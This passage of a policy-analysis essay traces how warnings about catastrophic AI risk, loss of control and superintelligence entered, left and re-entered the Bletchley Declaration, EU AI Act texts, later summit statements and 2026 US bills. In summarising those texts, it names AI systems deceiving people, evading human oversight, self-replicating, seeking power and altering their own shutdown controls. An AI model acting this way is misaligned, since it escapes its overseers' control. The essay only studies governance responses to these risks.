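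Nothing in the declaration corresponds to principle 22, on systems that improve or copy themselves. Governments had already addressed the subject elsewhere. The White House had included self-replication in its July commitments, and the G7 had included it in its code two days before the summit.

The declaration also omits AGI, superintelligence and existential risk. Britain's White Paper in March had discussed existential risk from AGI, so British officials could have used such language. But none of the published extracts from the October draft contains the terms, so there is no proof that negotiators removed a reference to existential risk, as there is for the clause on influence.

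*The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that the declaration "stops short of mentioning or directly alluding to AI takeover", but still graded the wording "maybe B+". *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Chinese academics at the summit named existential risk and wanted stricter measures. The governments, including China's, signed a text that did not use the term "existential risk".

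The declaration can be said to echo the Asilomar principles, but only in the sense that someone who knows them will recognise some of their concerns. "Descent" is the wrong word because every phrase in the risk paragraph has a closer precedent, usually in Britain's own documents, and the two most distinctive parts of the Asilomar list, the expected-impact rule and the controls on self-improvement, are missing.

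Some people were connected to both texts. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Asilomar principles, was one of the experts who reviewed the British discussion paper, according to the Government Office for Science. Elon Musk, another signatory, attended the summit. They could have brought the principles to the attention of British officials, but the wording shows no sign that they did.

### Criticism of the declaration

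Before the summit, more than 100 organisations and campaigners, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter to Rishi Sunak that the event marginalised the people AI was already affecting. The declaration's third paragraph does cover fairness, bias, privacy and human rights, and the governments call all of these issues "critically important". But the agenda for joint work is about frontier risk, and on the other issues the governments mostly welcome what existing organisations are doing. The critics were therefore right about where the new effort would go.

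Other critics objected that the declaration did not require anyone to do anything. Meyer called it "a solid start" but no game changer. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* was harsher and pointed to a "clear lack of steps for regulating the technology". But a binding text would probably not have won over both the United States and China within weeks. The phrase about "national circumstances" helped make agreement possible, though it also lets each government do as little as it chooses. The Carnegie Endowment credited the summit with later developments, including further summits on the British model and a planned UN scientific panel.

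The open letter also accused large technology companies of having too much influence. Britain had drawn on corporate definitions when defining the frontier, which gives this some support. Replacing "dangerous capabilities" with milder words also suited companies that sell the models. But there is no record of a company asking for the change, and governments that wanted to attract AI investment had their own reasons to prefer it. The British government went against the companies' apparent interest when it added "match" to the definition, which brought products already on sale within the declaration's scope.

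### The phrases in EU law

The declaration's language had its longest life in the EU.

| Text | Misuse and control | "Catastrophic" harm | Definition of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | Copied in recital 110 | Absent from the recital | "Match or exceed" kept |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Explained in more detail | Changed to "severe risks" | "Frontier" kept, without a definition |
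| Paris statement, February 2025 | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Explained in more detail | Absent from the four specified risks | Quotes the AI Act |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Changed to "potential security aspects" | Dropped | Dropped |

The European Commission's *Recital 110*, from the AI Act, shares 15 consecutive words with the declaration, from "from potential intentional misuse" to "alignment with human intent". EU lawmakers attributed the point to "international approaches" without naming Bletchley, but the match is long enough to leave little doubt that they took the wording from the declaration. They took most of the rest of the sentence from the G7's code of conduct, including the risks of models copying themselves or training other models, and of a chain reaction that affects "an entire city". The recital therefore puts self-replication,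 which the Bletchley negotiators had left out, in the same sentence as their phrase on control, though it does not use the word "catastrophic".

The recital creates no duty, but it helps to interpret the "systemic risk" that providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate under Article 55 of the Act. A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the leading general-purpose models. EU negotiators agreed the Act in December 2023, weeks after the summit, so the "match or exceed" wording probably also comes from the Bletchley Declaration or from the British definition behind it.

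The phrase now affects who has to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. They argued that the duties should apply only to the 5 to 15 or so companies at the frontier, which on their reading moves as models improve. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The experts warned that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years, most of them well behind the leaders.

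The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible causes includes misalignment with human "intent or values", self-replication and self-improvement (the subject of Asilomar principle 22), deception and "power-seeking behaviour". The list restores the idea of AI systems seeking influence, which the Bletchley negotiators had cut. The phrase "intent or values" combines the declaration's term, "intent", with principle 10's term, "values".

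Loss of control is one of four risks that companies following the Code must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company has to repeat the cycle of assessment and mitigation until the model's risk is acceptable. The Code also calls for scrutiny in proportion to systemic risk, and the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Together these provisions come close to the expected-impact rule in principle 21, but the Code cites the AI Act for proportionality, not Asilomar.

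The people who led the drafting had taken different sides in the earlier debates. Bengio chaired one working group, and Markus Anderljung, first author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, was vice-chair of another. Marietje Schaake chaired that second group. As a member of the European Parliament in 2016, she had proposed deleting the whole recital on AI surpassing human intellect. Nine years later, her name was on a text that lists self-improvement as a possible cause of losing control. Her working group may not have written that passage, so it is not firm evidence that she had changed her mind.

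### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more precise language than Bletchley, but fewer major powers endorsed it. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the summit's three texts. In the most detailed one, ministers from 27 countries and the EU replaced "catastrophic" with "severe". They said severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval. They also acknowledged the need to prevent "misuse or misalignment".

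The ministers agreed to work on thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this the first agreement of its kind. The ministers hoped to finish proposals before the Paris summit. China took part in the ministerial meeting but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

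The Paris statement of February 2025 omits the thresholds and is the first summit statement with none of the language on frontier risk. Both were already missing from the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the text officials sent to member states three days before the summit. That text praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but the only specific danger it connects with safety is to "information integrity". Most of it is about access to AI, jobs, energy and development. Krishnamurthy's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that China, India and more than 50 other countries signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The previous UK government had supplied most of the Bletchley language.

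In the Bletchley Declaration, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) says that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The drafters probably adapted the Bletchley sentence, replacing "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important".

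The same sentence is in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft of 10 February, so negotiators did not weaken it in the final week. That draft had already been revised, and an earlier version might have been stronger. At some point negotiators also renamed a proposed collection of shared tools. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that it began as the "AI Safety Commons", and the final text calls it the "Trusted AI Commons".

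Supporters of the New Delhi summit would say it had a different purpose. Singh (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, describes a series of summits that started with the existential risks of frontier AI and moved on to AI's practical effects in New Delhi, the first of the summits hosted by a country from the Global South. That account is fair to New Delhi but overstates how bold Bletchley was, since the 2023 declaration never mentioned existential risk.

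The New Delhi text attracted far more support than the Bletchley Declaration. The embassy's copy lists 89 countries and organisations, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, saw the wide support as a bad sign. In Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), she called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" and said the American signature showed it was "AI-industry approved".

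## Superintelligence in 2017 and frontier models in 2023

The Bletchley Declaration and Mady Delvaux's draft for the European Parliament both warned that people could lose control of AI, but they described different kinds of AI. In May 2016 Delvaux wrote about an AI that surpasses human intellect, which Asilomar principle 23 called superintelligence in January 2017. In 2023 the governments at Bletchley wrote about the most capable models that companies had built by then. Officials can list and test such models, so the newer description was far more useful for making rules. But it gave no reason to ask whether superintelligence should exist, a question American legislators returned to in 2026.

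### The two warnings side by side

In *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Delvaux (2016) put her warning in recital I, most of which the Parliament later cut. The Bletchley Declaration's warning is in the fourth paragraph of the text the UK government published.

| | Draft recital, 2016 | Bletchley risk paragraph, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | AI that could "surpass human intellectual capacity" | General-purpose models, and some narrow AI, that "match or exceed" today's most advanced |
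| Time | "Within the space of a few decades" | Now |
| How harm arises | People lose control of something more intelligent than they are | Someone misuses a model, or the model does not do what people intend |
| Evidence | None | No study or incident, but a reason: nobody fully understands what the models can do |
| Who must act | Nobody named | Governments and, in a later paragraph, developers above all |
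| What an official could check | Whether anyone is preparing | Which models are at the frontier and how they perform in tests |

Most of the other differences arise because the texts address different kinds of AI. No AI more intelligent than people existed in 2016, so Delvaux could only forecast one, and no company was responsible for it yet. The governments at Bletchley also included misuse, which does not require a very intelligent system, since a model that is worse at biology than a biologist could still help an amateur who knows none.

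Neither text cites evidence, so the declaration has less of an advantage there than one might expect. Still, a skeptical reader could check the declaration's claims by testing a model, but would have had to wait to check the recital's.

The most concrete rules in Delvaux's draft were about robots, and officials could check them. She defined a "smart robot" by features such as sensors, the ability to adapt to its surroundings and a "physical support", meaning a body. She proposed an EU register of advanced robots, and suggested that a registration number could link each one to a fund for compensating its victims. The register would not have covered an AI running in a data centre, even though the draft's most serious warning was about AI surpassing human intellect.

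### Why frontier models are easier to regulate

Recital I described nothing that an inspector could have checked. Under the Bletchley description, an inspector could ask a company for a list of its most capable models, test whether one of them helps a novice make a pathogen, and demand safeguards if it does. The governments at Bletchley planned for this kind of work, calling for "appropriate evaluation metrics" and tools for safety testing.

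Lawmakers can also replace the vague word "frontier" with a number, such as the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations for presuming systemic risk. Engineers commonly estimate the operations used in training by multiplying three numbers:

- the model's parameters, which are the values that training adjusts
- the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data
- six, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out the adjustments

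Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, operations. That is 63% of the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, so the presumption does not apply. Training the same model on 24 trillion tokens takes just over 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the presumption applies. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 3.6 times the threshold.

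The developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of data, so it can do this calculation before training. Once it knows a model will cross the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the European Commission. It can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are high enough. Nobody could have done a similar calculation in 2016 to find out whether an AI would surpass human intellect.

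The number of operations used to train a model is only a proxy for its danger. Models trained with more computing have generally been more capable. Governments could use the same measure against superintelligence, for instance through a treaty that caps the computing anyone may use for training and tracks chips to verify the cap.

### The costs of the newer description

The definition of a frontier model depends on the most capable models at the time, so a dangerous model no longer meets it once better ones overtake it, although it is as dangerous as before. Delvaux compares AI with human intellect, a standard that does not change as models improve.

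A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of capability every year, a model that took 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2024 could be matched in 2027 with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Growing budgets also push unremarkable models above the threshold, as the experts behind the EU's Code of Practice warned in 2025. The Commission can change the threshold, but it would have to do so repeatedly.

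A threshold based on training, such as the EU's, also does not account for how many copies of a model a company runs. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent's workday may be worth more or less than a person's, but the figure measures work that models do after training.

In July 2026, two members of the US House proposed a different threshold, based on revenue. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to be able to shut down their most advanced models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026). Better training methods cannot make that threshold obsolete, but it would not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

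The most serious problem with testing models one at a time is that nobody has to decide whether to build superintelligence. The regulator approves or rejects each product. If each model is a little more capable than the last and passes its tests, companies could reach superintelligence through a series of approvals, without any government having decided that it wanted the result. Delvaux asked for preparation, and Asilomar principle 23 set conditions for developing superintelligence. Neither proposed a ban, but both mentioned superintelligence by name, so readers could object to it.

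### The same concern or a different one

Some commentators treat the frontier language as a restatement of the old concern. Singh did so in discussing the Bletchley summit, as did Information Age in discussing the G7's code of conduct.

Others see a narrower concern. The forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* found no direct allusion to "literally-every-human-will-die risk" in the declaration. The 2024 OECD blog post distinguished "hypothetical scenarios" from the risks that the OECD's principles address.

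The case for continuity is strong on loss of control. The Bletchley definition of frontier AI is broader than superintelligence but includes it, because any AI that surpassed people would also surpass the models of 2023. The phrase "issues of control" would cover such an AI's escape.

The argument that Delvaux's recital raises a different concern rests on its reference to humanity's capacity "to be in charge of its own destiny". If a company built an AI far more capable than any person, and it obeyed every instruction and nobody misused it, it would raise neither of the problems named at Bletchley, which were misuse and loss of control. But people who left every important decision to the AI, because it always decided better, might still lose the capacity to direct their own future. The declaration's risk paragraph does not address this possibility.

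### The return of "superintelligence" and self-improvement

Self-improvement had returned to an official European text by July 2025, when the EU's Code of Practice listed it as a possible cause of losing control. "Superintelligence" returned mainly in Washington. On 25 March 2026, Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed laws on the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The findings in a draft dated the day before (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quote the 2023 letter calling for a pause and the later call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the Asilomar principles, published both texts, so the draft is a documented borrowing from the institute, though not from the principles themselves.

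In June, Representative Brad Sherman proposed widening a definition of AI in a House bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would add systems that may be able to cause "widespread loss of human oversight or control", or that show signs of self-awareness, such as the ability to maintain an internal model of themselves over time. Many ordinary robots track their own position and condition, so a literal reading might include them. The European Parliament had dropped a reference to self-aware robots in 2017.

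Some of the new interest comes from AI doing a growing share of AI research. Fortune reported that by September 2026 OpenAI believed it had built an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. In a July statement, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, had asked the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to pace automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is a direct response to that statement. The bill would have NIST track AI self-improvement, a subject of Asilomar principle 22, and it follows the 2023 approach of starting with measurement.

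Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reported that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban models that recursively self-improve, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The bill would be stricter than principle 22, which asks for controls but not a ban. Officials would also have to decide when AI-assisted research becomes self-improvement. OpenAI, for example, could argue that its models do not improve themselves because its intern carries out tasks "under human direction".

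Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the other proposal on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and set prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals who broke the law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the banned system as one that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is broader. It includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would also cover what most people call AGI. The Bletchley governments had also used "match or exceed", but for a comparison with other models rather than with humans.

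Human performance is easier to use as a standard than it was in 2016, because officials can give models and people the same tasks. They would still have to decide what counts as a "broad range", and companies whose models already outperform people at many tasks would have good reason to dispute that decision.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Sanders and Casar thus tied the older idea of superintelligence to the kind of dangerous capabilities that companies had been testing frontier models for since 2023. The list makes the ban easier to enforce, but a model can deceive people without being close to superintelligence, so the ban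 could cover much more than the bill's title suggests. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Politicians who have returned to the word "superintelligence" do not always use it as a warning. President Trump used it to promote AI at the UN General Assembly, where AI had become a major topic that week after incidents in which people lost control of AI systems, according to Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He told the assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The second remark is at odds with Asilomar principle 23, under which superintelligence should serve all humanity.

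The companies use both vocabularies. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and asks whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement. In *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026), Euronews reported on 1 December that OpenAI wanted to limit how powerful superintelligence could become, while Anthropic wanted companies to pace frontier development with safety measures.

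European institutions still mostly use the language of models and tests, though some politicians now make much starker comparisons. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reported that several members compared AI's potential risks to those of nuclear weapons in a debate that October. The Commission's representative spoke of model evaluation and verification. On 12 November the Parliament voted 405 to 133 to call for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (The Brussels Times, 2026) refers to technologies "with global security and societal implications" and does not mention superintelligence.

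Four days later the EU's chief scientific advisers issued a joint statement with the European Group on Ethics, which in 2018 had named the Asilomar list among the leading initiatives. The abstract of the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* does not mention superintelligence or self-improvement either. The advisers wrote that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" and recommended stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for AI that is highly autonomous or whose deployment would be hard to reverse.

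## Why the language was left out and why it returned

Few of the people who left extreme risks out of official AI texts, or who later put them in, explained why. Possible explanations can still be tested, because each predicts something about the wording, the timing or the drafters, though none fits every case. The two that best explain the omission are that drafters were writing about systems already in use and that they disagreed about superintelligence. The language returned mainly because of better models and a one-sentence statement on extinction, and at Bletchley also because the British government wanted to lead.

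### What studies of AI guidelines found

Researchers have coded several large collections of AI guidelines and found little mention of extreme risk in any of them. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) sorted the contents of 84 documents into eleven principles, none of which is about catastrophic or existential risk. The most common principle was transparency, which appeared in 73 documents. Guidelines on avoiding harm mostly concerned discrimination, violations of privacy and bodily injury.

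Their sample included the Asilomar AI Principles, which mention existential risk. They used "non-subversion", the title of Asilomar principle 17, as a code, but they had no code for existential risk. Their count is therefore good evidence of which subjects were common, but not of how rare warnings about existential risk were.

The same is true of Fjeld and colleagues' 2020 survey of 36 documents. It found eight themes, according to the summary in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022). The closest to loss of control is human control of technology, which appears in 69% of the documents.

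In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) scored 112 documents from January 2016 to July 2019 on 25 topics, one of which was AGI and existential threats. A topic scored 0 if it was absent, 1 for a minor mention and 2 for a substantive discussion. AGI and existential threats was among the six topics that received the least attention. Most of the documents that discussed AGI and existential threats called them uncertain or unrealistic, and not a current priority.

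Public bodies wrote 54 of those documents and covered an average of 16.6 of the 25 topics in each, compared with 15.5 for non-governmental organisations and 12 for companies. Governments covered AI ethics broadly, so a narrow scope does not explain why they left out catastrophic risk.

Corrêa and colleagues used the largest sample, 200 documents, and sorted the documents by the time horizon of their concerns. They classified 47% as short-term, 52% as both short-term and long-term, and 1.5% as purely long-term. The 52% figure is weak evidence of concern about extinction, because that group includes documents about jobs, autonomous weapons and the environment.

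Only three documents dealt solely with the long term. Judging by the percentages Corrêa and colleagues give, two were academic and one came from a non-profit, so none came from a government or a company. By the same calculation, about 60% of the government documents covered both the short and long term, while about 65% of the company documents covered only the short term.

In the preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) wrongly claimed that none of 21 guidelines discussed existential threats. The 21 included the Asilomar principles, which mention such risks, and a White House report with a passage on human extinction. In the published version, Hagendorff (2020) examined 22 guidelines and made the narrower claim that they do not discuss AGI. This is also wrong, because the sample included the Beijing AI Principles, which mention AGI and superintelligence.

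Corrêa and colleagues suggest four possible reasons for the lack of attention. The AI community may think the problems are not real, not urgent, or less urgent than others, or it may not know about them. Ignorance is easy to rule out for several official texts, because OECD staff had listed the Asilomar principles, the EU's expert group had cited them, and members of the European Parliament had Delvaux's warning in front of them when they cut it.

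### Doubt about superintelligence

If drafters left the language out because they doubted the idea, some of them should have considered it and set it aside. American officials did so in October 2016, three months before the Asilomar conference. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, describes an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems build ever more intelligent successors. In the report's worst case, people would lose control of their destiny or become extinct.

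The council's technology committee concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". One of its two arguments was that AGI was at least decades away. The report's covering letter called human-level general intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years, though a footnote gave expert forecasts ranging from 2030 to centuries away.

The other argument was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. Working on current security, privacy and safety problems would build the capacity to deal with larger ones later. The committee also supported research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

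The argument about policy does not depend on the forecast. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2030 could accept it if today's safety work was also the best preparation for superintelligence. But the argument fails for measures that help mainly against the larger danger. Strict controls on self-improving AI, which Asilomar principle 22 calls for, would do little to protect privacy or reduce bias in software, so only a government that took the fears seriously would have a reason to prepare them.

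The officials had heard the opposing case. Their request for comments drew 161 responses, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) presents submissions on AI safety alongside the committee's verdict. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to the report's comparison of AI with mobile computing, and suspected that officials knew it was too modest but wanted to avoid alarming the public. That motive is hard to reconcile with their decision to include the passage on extinction.

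The EU guidelines of 2019 also provide evidence that doubt was one reason for leaving the language out. They record that many members of the drafting group found the long-term examples unrealistic. However, the British government's 2021 strategy named the risk despite expressing doubts about AGI.

Hagendorff suggests that most guidelines come from people with a background in computer science, who are less inclined than philosophers to worry about AGI. The cases do not support this division between the professions. Metzinger and Floridi, both philosophers, took opposite sides in the EU's expert group, and hundreds of AI and robotics researchers signed the Asilomar principles.

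### Texts about systems already in use

Drafters thinking of existing products would probably define AI in ways that cover few future systems. The OECD did this in 2019 by referring to "human-defined objectives", and so did the European Commission's 2020 White Paper, which sorted applications by sector and use.

The dates in the sample compiled by Corrêa and colleagues also fit. Of the 200 documents, 129 appeared between 2017 and 2019, 61 of them in 2018 alone. The researchers suggest that well-known cases of harm helped cause the boom. A 2016 investigation had found racial bias in COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data for political advertising became a scandal. Drafters could ask what would have protected the victims in these cases, but they couldn't do the same for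 superintelligence, which had not harmed anyone.

Hagendorff also points out that the subjects guidelines mention most, such as fairness and privacy, are those for which engineers already had technical fixes. This practical explanation is more convincing than his theory about disciplines. In 2019 an official could ask a company to test its software for bias, but there was no comparable test for whether a system might one day escape control.

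This explanation works well for the OECD, where nobody is known to have proposed language on AGI. It works less well for the EU guidelines, which were also mainly about existing systems, because their first draft had a passage on self-improving AI that was later removed. A focus on current products can explain why nobody adds a warning, but it doesn't fully explain why someone would remove one.

### Getting many parties to agree

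If the language was left out because agreement was hard to reach, texts that needed more parties to agree should contain less about extreme risk. Texts from before 2023 roughly fit this pattern. Dubai's digital office, the British government and a Chinese expert committee each wrote something about future AI, while 42 governments at the OECD wrote nothing about it. The EU's expert group is the clearest case, because its members recorded their disagreement and then shortened the passage.

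Some cases do not fit the explanation that the need for broad agreement kept the language out. The European Parliament's committee removed the warning even though it could decide by majority. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU accepted the word "catastrophic", and Principle 21 passed the 90% threshold at Asilomar.

Who takes part seems to matter more than how many. The Asilomar organisers had invited people interested in the subject, and the Bletchley negotiators started from a British draft that already contained the warning, though the clause about AI systems seeking influence disappeared during negotiation. Bargaining can weaken a first draft, but no known OECD first draft contained such a warning.

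### Rights, growth and jobs

The best evidence that other aims displaced the warning is in the European Parliament amendments of October 2016. Schaake, Kallas and van Miltenburg wanted to delete the recital on human survival. They also tried to replace a recital about humankind standing "on the threshold of an era" of intelligent machines with one about the falling cost of producing goods and services, and the EU's values and fundamental rights. They proposed another recital on the "enormous economic and innovative benefits" of machine learning, which listed non-discrimination, due process and transparency as the challenges.

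The three gave no reasons, but together their amendments seem intended to shift the focus from the fate of humanity to markets and rights. Therese Comodini Cachia, Michał Boni and Tadeusz Zwiefka, members of the largest group, also had economic worries. They wanted to record the view of researchers and innovators that even a liability framework might be premature and hinder innovation.

Schiff and colleagues found a similar emphasis in their collection, where public bodies gave more attention to unemployment and economic growth than companies or non-governmental organisations did. The California Legislature's 2023 committee analysis of the Asilomar principles treated even extinction as a consumer-protection problem, mentioning the fear that AI could lead to extinction if companies kept putting profits above everything else.

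The British strategy of 2021 mentioned AGI even though it was mostly about skills, investment and growth. Human rights were a more common topic in company documents than in government ones. In the survey by Fjeld and colleagues, 88% of company documents referred to them, compared with 46% of government documents. Economic aims and concern for human rights explain most of what the government texts covered, but not why they left out even one sentence on catastrophic risk.

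### Shortening long lists

When drafters merge several lists into a few principles, they tend to drop whatever the lists don't share. California and the EU offer something close to a controlled comparison, because both used the Asilomar principles. California copied all 23, and "catastrophic or existential risks" stayed in the text without anyone in the Legislature having to argue for it. The EU's expert group worked from AI4People's condensed list, and the "do no harm" principle no longer included the Asilomar warnings.

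Rarity does not fully explain the omission. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found dignity in only 13 of their 84 documents, yet both the OECD and the EU group included it. Drafters had a reason to keep dignity because it was already part of human-rights law, while principle 21 had no comparable legal basis.

Condensing does not explain the final EU text either, because the expert group put self-improving AI back into its draft, in a separate section, and then took it out again. It also does not explain why the United Arab Emirates' 2022 guidelines left out Dubai's heading on increasingly intelligent AI.

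### Better models

Most of the official warnings came within a year of ChatGPT's release. If better models caused these warnings, official texts should have contained few of them before those models appeared and more as models kept improving.

Neither prediction quite holds. Dubai and China wrote about future AI in 2019, and Russia and the United Kingdom did so in 2021. NIST's framework, which mentions catastrophic risks, was mostly written before ChatGPT's release. The summit statements from Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 dropped the language on frontier risk while the models were improving quickly.

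Better models did change the kind of warning a government could write. In 2017 the warnings were about systems nobody had built. By 2023 testers had checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself, and the White House could ask companies to run such tests on their next models. This also supports the idea that the language had been left out because governments focused on existing systems. Once officials could describe the danger as something a current model might do, it fitted the way they already wrote rules.

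### Scientists and company heads

The May 2023 extinction statement is the best-documented cause of the language's return, since both the British government and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen cited it.

The British government had written about existential risk before the statement came out, so the statement's main effect was probably to make the subject respectable. Politicians could now quote hundreds of experts instead of having to defend the forecast themselves.

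### A host that wanted a role

Sunak told a technology conference in June 2023 that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. A summit needed a subject that existing bodies had not already taken, and frontier risk was one. If Britain's ambition helped bring back catastrophic-risk language, that language should be strongest in the texts Britain helped draft and weaker in others.

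The hosts' priorities fit the record of the summits better than the progress of AI does. Britain wrote the first draft of the Bletchley Declaration and co-hosted the Seoul summit, where ministers described loss of control in more detail. France and India then hosted with other priorities, and the warnings disappeared. The British summit also had a documented effect on the OECD's 2024 clause about overriding AI systems.

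But the summit's host does not fully explain why the language returned. Other governments led the White House commitments, the G7's code of conduct and President Biden's Executive Order, all of which preceded the summit. The 2026 bills on superintelligence in the US Congress did not depend on a summit host either.

### The dispute over money and lobbying

In 2023 critics also argued that the warnings had returned because someone was funding them, and some pointed to advocacy groups. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was financing AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had also funded OpenAI in the past. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from harms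 that were already happening. Horizon denied using the fellowships to pursue a policy agenda.

The funding is good evidence of access but much weaker evidence that fellows influenced the wording, since no known drafting record credits a fellow with any phrase in the 2023 texts. The same limitation applies to the Berkeley researchers' link with NIST.

Other critics blamed the companies. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to win rules that would hurt their open-source competitors. If he was right, the large companies would probably have wanted strict rules for future models and light ones for the products they were already selling.

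OpenAI's conduct partly fits this account. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for its views. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the US Senate to require licences for models above a certain level of capability. Some of the White House commitments of July 2023 also did not apply to models already on the market.

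Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the extinction statement, replied to Ng that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat. The companies' concern also predated the rules they were accused of seeking. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *The Challenge of AI Ethics* describes an agreement, made as part of DeepMind's sale to Google, that an ethics board would control any AGI DeepMind built. The companies' concern could still be both sincere and in their interest.

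The capture theory fits worst with what happened when lawmakers tried to turn the warnings into duties. Industry lobbying helped weaken California's SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk. The British government widened the companies' definition of frontier AI to include models already on sale. Company interest explains why so many of the 2023 texts were voluntary or focused on the next generation of models, but it is less convincing as the reason governments began to worry.

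Metzinger blamed industry in 2019 for weakening the EU's guidelines, including their treatment of long-term risk, and Ng blamed it in 2023 for promoting concern about the same kind of risk. Both could be right if the companies' interests had changed in between, since by 2023 a few of them were selling the models in question. But knowing that industry had influence isn't enough to predict whether it would play down the risk or emphasize it.

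### The explanations case by case

The table separates causes that a document supports from those that only fit the circumstances.

| Case | Outcome | Documented cause | Likely cause, by inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2016–2017 | Warning cut | None | Dislike of speculation; focus on rights and growth |
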